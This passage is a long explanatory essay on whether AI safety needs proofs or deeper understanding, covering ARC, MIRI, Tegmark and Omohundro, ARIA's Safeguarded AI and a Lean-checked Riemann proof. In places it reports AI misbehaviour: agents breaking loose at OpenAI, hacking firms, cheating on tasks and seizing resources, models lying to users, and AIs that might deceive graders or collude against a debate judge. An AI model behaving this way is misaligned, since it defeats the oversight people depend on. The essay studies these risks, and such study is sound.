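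They proved that this takes about *n*/*ε*² operations, so the method's advantage over sampling grows with the network's width. The proof holds on average over networks with random weights when the fixed function is a polynomial and the required error is small enough. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many operations as sampling to reach the same accuracy.

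The method did even better on rare events. Running a network *N* times reveals almost nothing about events with a probability far below 1/*N*. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), the method used a similar amount of computation and was sometimes within 30 percent of the right answer for events a hundred times less likely than 1/*N*. ARC hopes eventually to train AI systems against such estimates, so that training could reduce the chance of a disaster that had never occurred in any test.

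But these networks were untrained, with random weights. Training creates connections that the method isn't built to track, and ARC expects trained networks to be much harder to analyze. The method also breaks down as networks get deeper, according to AIcrowd, which is running a contest with ARC to improve on it.

Some of the concepts are unfinished too. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants its estimates to be "mechanistic", which roughly means made without assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of its researchers, says ARC has no clear definition of the word. ARC therefore still needs deconfusion, even though it is relaxing the demand for proof.

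Christiano returned to run ARC in 2026 and gave his odds in *Returning to ARC*. He thinks it very likely that everything a computer does has a good explanation, but more likely than not that finding the explanation is much harder than training the network. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 percent. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC may well find out within a year.

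### When nobody gets a second try

Clear concepts could be enough for a first critical try if the system had few separate ways to fail and its developers had left a wide margin. The question about burning the atmosphere met these conditions because it came down to whether the air would lose energy faster than it gained it. An AI that rewrites itself thousands of times has many separate ways to fail, unless it can survive a bad change. Its developers would need protection against an error in any of the rewrites, which a machine-checked proof can provide however many there are. A heuristic estimate might also be enough if it were reliable for trained networks and gave a low enough risk for the whole run. With either method, the developers would still have to discover any wrong assumption like the one about lithium-7 beforehand, in an experiment that could fail without killing anyone.

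## Did MIRI ask for proof or for understanding?

Yudkowsky's early case for proof was also about an AI that rewrites itself, but many readers thought he was asking for much more. People have argued for over a decade about what MIRI wanted, partly because "proof" could mean any of these:

- a proof that a finished AI will behave well in the world
- a proof that a change the AI makes to its own program is correct, or at least won't be catastrophic
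- proofs about simplified, imaginary agents, which researchers write to find out whether they understand a problem

### Proofs for the AI to find

In a mailing-list comment from September 2005, Yudkowsky explained what he meant by "provable" when he wrote about Friendly AI, his name for an advanced AI that is good for people. He began with the example of computer chips, where a machine can verify a proof that a design is correct if people choose the intermediate statements, though no known algorithm could prove it by itself within the age of the universe. He hoped that an AI could prove its own rewrites correct too, once it could reason at least as well as a human mathematician.

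Yudkowsky wanted such proofs because a long proof from consistent axioms is as reliable as a short one, with "no independent sources of failure" to add up over thousands of steps. He didn't say the proofs would be certain, since the axioms might be inconsistent. MIRI later reprinted the comment in a footnote, along with several remarks from 2008.

In December 2008 he put the hope more strongly, describing programmers with "strong insight into intelligence" who create a mind capable of "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications". He said he could see no other way to aim precisely enough to get a Friendly AI. So he wanted both understanding, to build the first version, and proof, to keep later versions from going wrong.

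The word "noncatastrophic" is awkward here because catastrophes happen in the world, so proving that a self-modification won't cause one would seem to require a model of the world. In 2013 Yudkowsky described a narrower worry about changes to the code that affects how an AI represents or interprets its goals. Those changes happen inside a computer chip, where events are highly predictable. If a change counts as noncatastrophic when it leaves the goals intact, the proof can be entirely about the program. But such a proof would show only that the goals stay the same, whether they are good or bad.

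Two remarks from October 2008 are less clear. In a forum comment, Yudkowsky mentioned a Friendly AI that "(provably correctly) self-improves", which fits his 2005 explanation. In a post that month, he wrote "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining the phrase. Of the remarks in the footnote, this is the closest to a request for proof that the finished AI is good.

### The slogan of 2013

By 2013 MIRI's staff were trying to avoid phrases like "provably Friendly", because people kept taking them as promises of certainty. That year MIRI published a post denying that it offered certainty. People could never be sure that a formal specification of friendliness captured everything they cared about, or that their reasoning contained no mistakes. MIRI expected the specification to be harder to write than one for computer security, because it involves a lot of philosophy, which people are "notoriously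 bad" at.

Proofs can also leave out physical facts. Security proofs usually ignore how much power a computer uses and the radiation it gives off, but attackers have broken encryption by measuring one or the other.

Yet the same post contained a slogan that sounded like a demand for proof. According to the slogan, "If we prove it correct, it might work", but without a proof "it definitely won't work". This makes proof necessary but not sufficient. MIRI gave reasons for thinking that proofs help, such as their precision, but none that would justify "definitely".

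The slogan also doesn't specify what "it" refers to. According to a footnote, MIRI did not expect to verify an entire AGI, or think that it would necessarily have to. Early AGIs might be built in layers, with only the top layer of control designed so that it could be formally verified. That is a much smaller demand, but anyone who skipped the footnote could reasonably have thought that MIRI wanted a proof of the whole system.

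In another footnote, the post's author reported finding no case of Yudkowsky using the phrase "provably friendly", and guessed that if he had used it, he probably meant proofs about the AI's internal structure, "not proofs about its behavior in the physical world". In October 2014, after a reader pointed out the passages from 2005 and 2008, the author added them to the footnote. The passages mostly support the guess, because an AI's rewrites of its own program are internal, but they also show how Yudkowsky's own words could have misled readers.

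### The charge of changing reasons

The most pointed criticism came in a 2014 forum thread, after someone cited the 2013 post to show that MIRI had never promised a proof of friendliness. A critic replied that all of MIRI's public research nevertheless seemed to be about formal proof systems. The critic saw no work on testing, confining an AI, fail-safes, layers of defence, or estimating the probability of failure.

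Someone answering for MIRI said that methods such as testing require more knowledge of the system than anyone yet had about AGI. But mathematical logic, they said, was useful for building toy models, which could give researchers a general idea of the problems of controlling an AGI.

This made the critic more suspicious, being wary of people who give one reason for what they do, hear it criticised, and then say they had a different reason all along. The critic said MIRI had originally argued that nobody could confine or test a self-improving AI, so people had to get it "provably right on the first try". The critic thought the toy models were a better reason, but doubted the judgement of anyone who changed reasons and still concluded that their original plan was best.

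MIRI's defender asked who had ever said "provably right on the first try". The critic had quoted Yudkowsky several times, but none of the quotations contained the phrase. In one, Yudkowsky planned to finish a decision theory for self-modifying systems, implement it and run the AI. In another, he said that saving humanity depended, metaphorically, on nine people and a brain in a box in a basement. The defender added that the demand made little sense, because nobody can write a formal specification of the entire universe and verify an AI against it. MIRI wanted a "sufficient guarantee" of friendly behaviour before anyone passed a point of no return, and did not expect this to be a definite proof.

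Yudkowsky's remarks from 2005 and 2008 would have been better evidence for the critic, because in them he hoped that a real AI would prove things about its own code. That is a very different use of proof from studying toy models. By 2013 he was much less definite, writing that it was neither obvious nor certain that work on the Löbian obstacle, the main difficulty for his tiling agents, brought anyone closer to building a Friendly AI. He added that people who could build one might solve the obstacle as a side effect of something else. But he thought researchers learned more from finding out whether a proof worked than from arguing in words.

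MIRI's main reason for working on proofs did change. In 2008 MIRI expected the AI to need them, but by 2013 they were mostly a way for researchers to learn. This change came before the critic's complaint, so the complaint can't have caused it. MIRI's defender also spoke only about its research "these days" and didn't say that the reason had always been the same.

The critic's quotations suggest a less embarrassing explanation for why MIRI's reason changed. Yudkowsky had once expected to build the AI himself, and anyone about to run a program that rewrites itself needs the rewrites to be correct. MIRI later hoped to help other developers, who would need ideas they could learn and use. This explanation fits the dates, but the quotations don't establish that it is the right one.

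### Half a proof

One participant in the thread imagined a two-part proof that an AI is friendly. The first part would show that the AI could study a sample of simulated people and correctly work out what "do what I mean" requires. The second would show that the AI would then pursue whatever it had worked out. The participant thought the first part would obviously be very hard to prove and the second probably much easier.

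The proofs about internal properties that MIRI's defender had in mind are mostly like the second part. They could show that an AI keeps its goals and acts on them. But most of the specification gap is in the first part. The reply that MIRI wanted only internal proofs therefore makes MIRI's demand more realistic by leaving out much of what people would want to know.

Another critic thought proofs might even make an AI harder to correct. If the proof depends on fixed goals, people have to get the goals right at the start, and can't later tell the AI to stop doing something because it isn't nice. A corrigibility paper by Soares and colleagues, published the following year, shows that MIRI also wanted an AI that people could correct.

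### What changed in 2018

MIRI's first research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, came out in 2014 and included the problem of tiling agents. From then on, embedded agency was one of MIRI's main priorities.

Four years later, Soares adopted "deconfusion" as the name for what such research was meant to achieve. In the same post, MIRI said that resolving basic confusions had been its goal "for many years", so it was again explaining old work with a new word.

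Soares agreed that MIRI's strategy didn't make much sense without the concept of deconfusion. He quoted Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, as saying that without it, MIRI's efforts "would strike me as mostly inane". If a board member needed the concept to see the point of the research, outsiders could understandably have mistaken the work for a failed attempt at provable safety.

MIRI had this aim before it called it "deconfusion," though. In 2013, Yudkowsky presented the tiling work as a way to remove confusion when he compared it to describing a perfect chess program. So MIRI was right that it had long wanted to remove confusion, but this had not always been its only reason for wanting proofs.

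The work itself changed only in part. MIRI continued its research on agent foundations and started a new programme of building software to test the researchers' intuitions, much of it in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians. One aim was to find a replacement for gradient descent that people could understand and align from the start. Soares said these methods would not be ready for tasks like sorting cat pictures any time soon. He also warned that anyone who wasn't excited about logical inductors probably wouldn't like the new work either, since it approached the same sort of problem from new angles.

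While working on the new programme, Soares came across a solution to the original version of the tiling problem. He mentioned it only as an example of how different lines of research had turned out to connect. Ten years earlier, Yudkowsky had seen no way to build a Friendly AI without provable self-modification.

In 2008, the test of a self-modification was whether the AI could prove it correct or noncatastrophic, but by 2017 MIRI's test was whether people could still understand the result. According to a MIRI strategy statement from that year, developers would need to explain the purpose of all of an AGI's important computation, and to state and check every basic assumption behind their case that it was safe. They should allow only modifications that left them able to give such an explanation.

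The new standard is not obviously easier to meet, and developers might still use a proof to check an assumption. One problem that Soares used to attract recruits in 2018 was whether there is a "loophole-free way to upper-bound the amount of optimization" inside an optimiser. A convincing answer would probably include a theorem, but researchers would first have to define the amount of optimisation.

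### Too slow

Soares wrote in 2018 that "none of us expect this research to die soon". By 2022, according to a colleague at MIRI, he and Yudkowsky felt that their past alignment research had failed and knew of no new direction promising enough to focus on. The colleague, who had not checked this wording with either of them, said the research had produced results, but too slowly given how soon they expected AGI. Some of MIRI's researchers continued the older programmes.

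This judgement was about the speed of progress. A theory that arrives after the first critical try can't help anyone get through it, so on MIRI's own terms slow progress was enough to count as failure. The colleague didn't say that anyone had given up because a proof was missing or because deconfusion was the wrong aim.

The goal they had missed was also more modest than proving that an AI would be good for everyone forever. MIRI's 2017 plan was for a limited AI that could do a small set of scientific and engineering tasks, enough to end the period of greatest danger. People could then take their time over harder questions, such as what they ultimately wanted.

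In the same 2022 discussion, another researcher doubted that a limited AI would be easier to align. For an AI that puts a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects, for example, "undesirable side effects" would be very complicated to define, whereas "what this agent wants" might have a fairly short mathematical definition. An AI could then find out what people want by identifying the programs their minds were running before anyone switched it on, so harming people afterwards would not change the answer.

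Yudkowsky replied that training a dangerously intelligent AI to do what people ultimately want would be much harder than training it to accept correction. He argued that all the training data would come from systems at safe levels of intelligence, and that people could not reliably grade the AI's answers because it might deceive or kill them. He and the other researcher disagreed about which concept would be easier to make precise and get into a machine. Yudkowsky's choice was far from certain to succeed, since MIRI had been unable to write down satisfactory goals for an AI that accepts being switched off.

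### "No"

In August 2025, shortly before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) presented MIRI's position as a warning about the limits of researchers' knowledge. Bensinger and colleagues expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods".

In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "No" to the question of whether they want provably safe AI. They argue that a literal proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, because people might be wrong about how the real world works. They quote Albert Einstein's 1921 remark that the laws of mathematics are not certain as far as they refer to reality. They also doubt that such a proof would be worthwhile, and they approve of society taking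 justified risks. They compare the situation to a car heading for a cliff and say that they are not complaining about its seat belts.

This "No" is hard to reconcile with the 2013 slogan. If a Friendly AI definitely won't work without a proof, and the proof is impossible, nobody can build one that works. MIRI's leaders did not want that conclusion. Soares wrote in 2018 that if humanity never built AGI and never realised its potential, the tragedy would be comparable to AGI wiping everyone out.

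The two statements are compatible only if they refer to different proofs. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it impossible to prove how an AI will behave in the world. The proof MIRI called essential in 2013 would then have to be about something narrower, such as the top layer of control. On that reading, MIRI never clearly asked for a proof of good behaviour in the world, although the slogan made it sound as if it had.

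The answer doesn't settle whether an AI that rewrites itself should have to prove each rewrite correct. Yudkowsky could consistently reject a proof about the world and still want a proof of each rewrite, because that proof is about a program on a chip. Einstein's remark applies to chips too, but engineers can build and test a chip to match a mathematical description far more closely than any description could match the whole world.

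The comparison with a car also doesn't establish how much understanding would be enough. It is a good answer to people who think Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about a tiny remaining risk, but a developer who wanted to satisfy them would still need to know what to show.

### The summer of 2026

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's forum name) and Sabien (2026) looked back at the year on the book's first anniversary that September. AI agents had begun breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, and in July they hacked other companies. Large groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and to get resources and internet access. They argued, pressured one another and chose leaders. Several of these groups formed over the summer, each starting from scratch after the last had been wiped out.

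In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined a single mind that modified itself with "deterministic precision". The agents Yudkowsky and colleagues describe, however, caused trouble by working together. Even if each agent had proved every change to its own program correct, those proofs would not have shown what the group would do. A theory for such systems has to cover how agents influence one another as well as how one agent changes.

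That August, Yudkowsky had debated Geoffrey Irving for 90 minutes at ILIAD III, a conference on alignment. Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and then at the UK's AI Security Institute, was now chief scientist of Resolution, a new research organisation. To find out where they differed, the two took turns stating a belief while the other held up a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky began by saying that aligning a superintelligence was "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors" (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Irving signalled strong disagreement.

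In an interview that June, Irving had said that AI companies' plans might work but that nobody had a strong argument that they would. All the evidence comes from models that are still worse than people in important ways, and he expects things to change once models surpass the people supervising them. He gave the example of Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind researchers trained in about 2022, mainly to answer factual questions. It was fairly good at not saying racist things. When they also trained it to write poetry, it still avoided racism in its factual answers but readily wrote horrible racist poems.

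With a useful theory, developers could predict when good behaviour will fail to carry over like this. Irving doesn't think the theory has to provide a complete proof of safety. Researchers might show that one family of training methods works and that another runs into a particular obstacle, so that companies know which to develop and which to abandon. A result showing that a popular method can't work might also be a good reason to slow down.

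Much of the debate was about scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people supervise AI systems that are more capable than the people are. In the June interview, Irving had explained the hope behind it with a story about Lyndon Johnson. As majority leader of the US Senate, Johnson could decide when to call a vote. He would watch senators come and go, remember how each would vote, and call the vote when enough of his opponents were out of the room. Irving thinks a rival with the same skill could have pointed out the trick and got the rule changed.

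In the same way, developers might train two AI systems to expose each other's tricks to a human judge. To rely on this with a superintelligence, they would need to know when honest criticism beats deception, even if the judge can't follow everything the AIs understand. A theorem could establish this for a precisely defined contest. Researchers would still have to show that real training produces AIs that play the contest as the theorem assumes and don't cooperate against the judge.

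## What became of the plan to deploy only provably safe AI?

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro asked for proof that an AI will behave well in the world, though MIRI's leaders may never have done so. The title of Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper calls provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI".

Tegmark and Omohundro made a modest version of this claim and a bold one. The modest version is that only proof can *guarantee* control, which is nearly true by definition because they accepted nothing weaker than a proof as a guarantee. The bold version is that proof is probably the only way to avoid an existential catastrophe. They argued that a hostile AI could manipulate people's beliefs and manufacture evidence that a system is safe, but couldn't fake a valid proof. They also asked whether human survival was worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion, when the world produced about $105 trillion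 a year.

They wanted machines to require proofs at every point where an AI could do harm. Suppose terrorists use an AI to design a virus, order the DNA from a laboratory and spread the virus with drones. The design software, its chips, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each need a proof of safety to work, so the plot could fail at any stage.

In a talk published that December, Tegmark said that by "provable" he meant harm should be "impossible according to the laws of physics", not the weaker sense of persuading a judge. He also said that AGI without provable safety bounds, or at least quantitative ones, should be illegal, just as companies can't sell a drug without knowing how often it has bad side effects. The drug standard is much lower than physical impossibility, because those figures come from clinical trials, which are tests and not proofs.

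He gave a small example of progress, in which he and Ziming Liu trained a neural network to add binary numbers. An automated tool then analyzed the network and wrote a Python program that used the same method. They proved in Dafny that the program adds any two numbers correctly. This shows that people can sometimes replace a network with a program they can verify, but the specification was easy to write because addition already has an exact definition.

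### Programs instead of networks

In his November 2025 talk, Tegmark proposed dropping the idea of deploying the most powerful neural networks. Developers would instead use the networks to discover new knowledge and methods, then have AI turn these into ordinary programs with proofs. Tegmark said that if Yoshua Bengio invented a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write the program and then verify it, rather than put him on board to steer.

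This was less of a change than it sounds, since Tegmark and Omohundro had already expected that the powerful systems people deployed would generally not be neural networks. The goal changed more. In 2023 they wanted AGI made of proof-carrying code, and powerful hardware that would run only such code. In 2025 Tegmark spoke of "controllable tool AI", which he thought could do much of what people want from superintelligence, such as curing cancer. His main example of work in progress was verifying the messaging app Signal.

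He didn't mention the laws of physics, special hardware or a legal ban. The talk lasted only a few minutes, so he may still want all three. But the newer proposal is much easier to start, because one company can replace one network with a verified program without waiting for every chip maker to cooperate.

The network still has to run while it learns and while it exports its knowledge. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of what they know. Cats can't write any of their knowledge down as code, people can write down a modest fraction, and something close to superintelligence might manage much more. If he is right, the method works best with the networks that are most dangerous to run. Developers could therefore face their first critical try in the laboratory, even if they never released the network.

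### The gatekeeper

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme had £59 million of public money for a similar ambition. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis, proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let a powerful AI act only within agreed limits. For a system that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid, the work would go roughly like this:

1. AI models of about human ability help experts write a mathematical model of the grid and a limit on the acceptable risk. People review every change, as programmers review each other's code.
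2. A training process turns a powerful AI model into a controller for the grid, favouring controllers that are easy to verify.
3. Another AI, which could be far more capable than people, searches for a proof that the risk stays below the limit in every starting condition the model allows.
4. A proof checker, itself formally verified, examines the proof. The operators deploy the controller only if the checker accepts it.

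In Dalrymple's example of a limit, the probability that someone comes to harm when the AI acts, but would not have come to harm if it had done nothing, must be below one in 10,000. Someone still has to define "harm" before this formula is exact. The formula also doesn't distinguish an accident that hurts one person from a disaster that hurts a million, so engineers would need further limits for large disasters.

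Dalrymple designed the programme to answer three kinds of sceptic. Some thought nobody could ever write a formal specification of real-world safety, and he planned to answer them with a modelling language and a proof checker. Others thought such a specification might be possible, but that an AI which provably met it could never compete with ordinary AI. He planned to answer them with a trained controller that beat unverified ones in simulation. The rest thought that even a competitive system would find no users, and he planned to answer them with an organisation that used such a controller in its real operations.

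Dalrymple's biggest hope was for an international agreement to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. The agreement would have to be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no party could do better by changing only its own choice. But a party that left could profit from unrestricted AI immediately. His simplified model suggested that the parties might still stay if the safe route took less than 15 years and produced more than 5 percent of unrestricted AI's value in the meantime. By the end of that period, verified systems were supposed to be able to defend humanity against rogue AI.

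### The £18 million that ARIA didn't award

Step 2 and much of steps 1 and 3 belonged to the programme's machine-learning track. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals issued that June, offered a single organisation £18 million, nearly a third of the whole budget, to run "a secure production facility". The most capable AI would stay contained there while it produced narrower applications with mathematical guarantees.

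ARIA required a British non-profit with strong cybersecurity and a board whose only mission was to serve humanity. These conditions reflected a danger Dalrymple had pointed out in 2024, that a reliable method for making an AI satisfy any specification would also help people who wrote harmful ones.

The deadline was 1 October 2025. Dalrymple called off the selection before anyone won the money. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025, he recalled telling two colleagues that he would probably choose nobody. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, suggested stopping right then.

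Dalrymple's reason was that the last four or five leading AI models had all been more capable than he expected. He no longer saw much value in paying a team to develop abilities that general-purpose models would soon have anyway. ARIA said it still believed as strongly in the programme's vision.

Events have supported him on proof search. Within a year, Claude, a general-purpose model, had written the proofs about 123 software libraries. But the cancelled track was also supposed to find ways to train verifiable neural networks, and proofs about ordinary code don't show that AI companies will develop such networks by default. Those companies have many reasons to make models better at writing proofs, but fewer to make the models themselves easier to verify.

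### Fortifying the targets

Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, took over as director, and Dalrymple became its technical advisor. In May 2026 Ammann published a new thesis, also called *Safeguarded AI*, giving two reasons for the change of plan. AI had progressed faster than expected, so the £18 million would go towards the programme's tools instead. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient.

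ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page describes another failed assumption, that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. ARIA had hoped to demonstrate a safer way of offering such AI to users, but a gatekeeper can't protect people from a dangerous model that anyone can download and run without one. ARIA therefore cancelled a planned round of funding for applications such as energy grids and made cybersecurity the first priority.

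The main proofs in the 2024 plan were about what an AI would do, but most of the first proofs under the new plan will be about systems an AI might attack. Dalrymple's leading example in the November interview was a verified firewall for the connections that control power grids, water systems and air traffic. Many of these connections once ran over dedicated wires and now run over the internet.

HACMS, a programme run by the American military research agency DARPA, set a good precedent by building formally verified components into real vehicles, including a helicopter that carries people. The components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

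ARIA has since opened a rolling call for teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each finished system. This combination is sensible because attackers who break into software with a valid proof have probably found a threat that the specification or assumptions left out, and the builders can correct the omission before anyone relies on the system.

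### What people still have to check

Ammann writes that as verification grows, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". A checker can handle the proofs, so people can concentrate on the specifications. That work becomes more important because one mistake in a specification now affects everything built on it.

Her thesis describes two kinds of tool for this. Elicitation tools would help people state what they want, including things they know from experience but have never written down. Auditing tools would help them check whether a specification matches what they want, by showing them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

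A water company that wanted a verified firewall, for instance, might start with the rule that only messages signed with an operator's secret key can reach the pumps. An elicitation tool might prompt the company to specify what the pumps should do if the connection fails. An experienced engineer may know that some should keep running and others should stop, though this isn't written down anywhere. An auditing tool might then generate a scenario in which a thief steals an operator's laptop, signs a message with the key on it and turns off the pumps, even though the firewall meets its specification. The company could then decide whether to require two operators to sign dangerous commands or accept the risk.

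People may also disagree about the answer. Residents might want a much lower risk of losing their water than the company is willing to pay for. Ammann wants to use economics and voting theory to find ways to combine such preferences, including when people are unsure of their own. She also wants software to compare incoming data with the mathematical model while a system runs, because a proof may stop applying when the world no longer matches the model.

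A regulator who receives a valid proof from a company also needs some reason to believe that the proof describes the system the company is actually using. Sometimes the company will have to provide that reason without revealing its trade secrets.

Dalrymple's 2024 plans for the programme already addressed these concerns. They included software for eliciting people's goals and auditing models of the world, and groups of affected people who would deliberate about acceptable risks and decide whether each new system could go ahead. Ammann keeps the deliberation, but the groups no longer make that decision, because the programme no longer expects to control the deployment of powerful AI.

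### How much did they give up?

The programme has backed away from the 2024 plan's central demand that powerful AI should reach the world only through a gatekeeper. Ammann still hopes working examples will change what people think is possible, but she doesn't expect agreement in time.

The programme's standard is still a proof that a machine can check, and its tools are now meant for a wider range of uses, including software, hardware and groups of AI agents. The programme also still includes neural networks. Ammann concedes that an ordinary proof that a network will keep a power grid stable may not be achievable, and proposes using certificates instead.

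One kind of certificate is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is never negative and keeps falling until a system settles. Suppose a controller halves the grid's deviation from its proper frequency every second, from 0.4 hertz to 0.2 and then 0.1. The square of the deviation is then a Lyapunov function. It falls to a quarter of its value every second, so the deviation must shrink towards zero. Nobody could write down such a function by hand for a real grid, but people might train an AI to propose one and have a small, trusted program check that it always falls. This would be a proof about a neural network's behaviour, but it would cover only one job and hold only if the model of the grid was accurate.

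There is less evidence of a move towards the conceptual problem. The work on specifications helps people express and check what they want from a particular system. It isn't meant to explain what a goal is or when a program counts as an agent, and somebody securing a water system doesn't need to know. But Ammann wants specifications to come close to what the people affected "would endorse on reflection", which is a more ambitious standard than her first applications require. Though a few weeks of interviews might be enough to meet it for a firewall, it would be very hard to say what that standard means for an AI that advises a government during a pandemic, let alone put it into a formula.

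Dalrymple's own views have changed far more than the programme's official reasons suggest. He took part in two online dialogues in early 2026 under his usual nickname, davidad. One of them, *Is there a natural abstraction of good*, discusses his belief that recent language models have grasped what it means to be good, which makes alignment "much much easier than I had thought". His interviewer, Gabriel Alfour, objected that the models regularly lie to their users. Dalrymple agreed that they often try to, and said he would still require them to use formal verification tools in critical systems. He also admitted that existing benchmarks don't measure the change he sees. Much of his confidence comes from long conversations with the models, which are poor evidence about the behaviour of far more capable systems.

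In the other dialogue, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, Vals and David Dalrymple (davidad) discuss what should happen next. Dalrymple puts the risk at 5 to 8 percent, which he still considers unacceptable. He thinks it would have been better to pause AI development in 2023. But he thinks dangerous abilities are now so close to being freely available that people need aligned superintelligence as soon as possible, partly to rewrite all critical software as verified code. Verification would then remove the mistakes and deceptions that remain in AI systems whose aims are mostly good.

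That is the reverse of theory-first alignment, because the powerful AI comes first and then writes the proofs. ARIA has not given this as a reason for changing the programme. Ammann lists as an open question whether her team should assume that the most capable models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030". A checker can reject any bad proof an AI writes, but the programme also wants AI to help people write and audit specifications, and an AI with aims of its own could lead them to overlook something.

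## If AI can prove theorems, what is still missing?

Dalrymple's hopes depend on AI that can write proofs. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean and no paper, explaining that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

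Within a day, other people had confirmed that the proof was correct without first having to understand the argument. For anyone hoping for machine-checkable proofs about AI, this is an excellent demonstration of what a prover can do. But alignment is not yet a precise question, whereas the Riemann hypothesis was one long before anyone could answer it.

### A question that was ready in 1859

The hypothesis is about the zeta function,

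ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Here *s* is a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part. The sum settles on a value only if the real part is above 1, but mathematicians extend the function in a standard way to every other *s* except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured that at all its other zeros the real part is exactly 1/2. If true, this would tightly limit how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread.

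Jeffrey Lagarias later found an equivalent claim that a schoolchild with a calculator can check one number at a time. For a whole number *n* above 1, let *H* be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. The Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if the divisors of every such *n* add up to less than *H* + *e*^*H* × log *H*. The divisors of 12, for example, add up to 28, and the bound is about 28.3. Two people who disagree about whether a particular number obeys this rule can settle it by calculation.

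### Certifying a proof that nobody has followed

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons for trusting the proof.

1. **The statement is right.** Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it on their own machines without errors.
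3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent programs compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement and found that they match exactly.
4. **The proof is valid.** Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of them come with their own proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false one.

Computers can do nearly all the work in the last three. The first requires people who understand what the hypothesis means, and they finished it before the proof existed.

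It isn't always so easy. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line version of Fermat's last theorem that looks correct. It states that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* when *n* is at least 3 and the other letters are natural numbers. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Other statements are far longer. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet have. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, about 38 came with code that doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI never said it did.)

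Buzzard's most interesting case is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The AI company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of it. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who has carefully checked all the ones that matter. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. This makes sense, because an error in describing one of the groups would probably leave a real group off the list, making the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove.

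A safety theorem can be proved even if its definitions are wrong. Suppose an engineer defines "harmful action" incorrectly, so that no action counts as harmful. The theorem that an AI never takes a harmful action is then true of every AI, and its proof is about one line long. A prover working on a hard safety theorem will succeed sooner if somebody has made this sort of mistake.

### What did mathematicians learn?

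In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them. A result about fluids with a readable proof came first, and the result about the zeta function, whose proof was only in Lean, came last.

Work to digest the proof began quickly. By 22 November the mathematician Michael Rubinstein had used three AI systems to draft a 265-page guide to it. Rubinstein (2026) says in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the guide still reduces the result to thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Three days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. That is a large improvement, but a Lean proof of that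 length still doesn't explain the result.

Some mathematicians think explanation was always the goal. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis quotes Bill Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", and not theorems by themselves. One of the results Bessis is proudest of was easy to state and prove once he had done the hard work of inventing the right definitions. He later used one of those definitions to settle a well-known conjecture. He argues that solving a big problem used to be good evidence of a new idea, so rewarding theorems also encouraged new concepts. Before Alpöge's announcement, he had imagined an AI company producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and asked what mathematicians would say.

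Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, reports the same worry among mathematicians, that proofs lose value as a sign of understanding once machines can produce them without it. In the earlier forum debate about AI safety, a participant treated a missing proof as a sign that people didn't understand their system. That argument is weaker now that an AI could prove something about a system nobody understands. But a missing proof may also be more informative than it used to be. If a very good prover has tried hard and failed, the most likely explanations are that the statement is false or that people haven't managed to write down the statement they meant.

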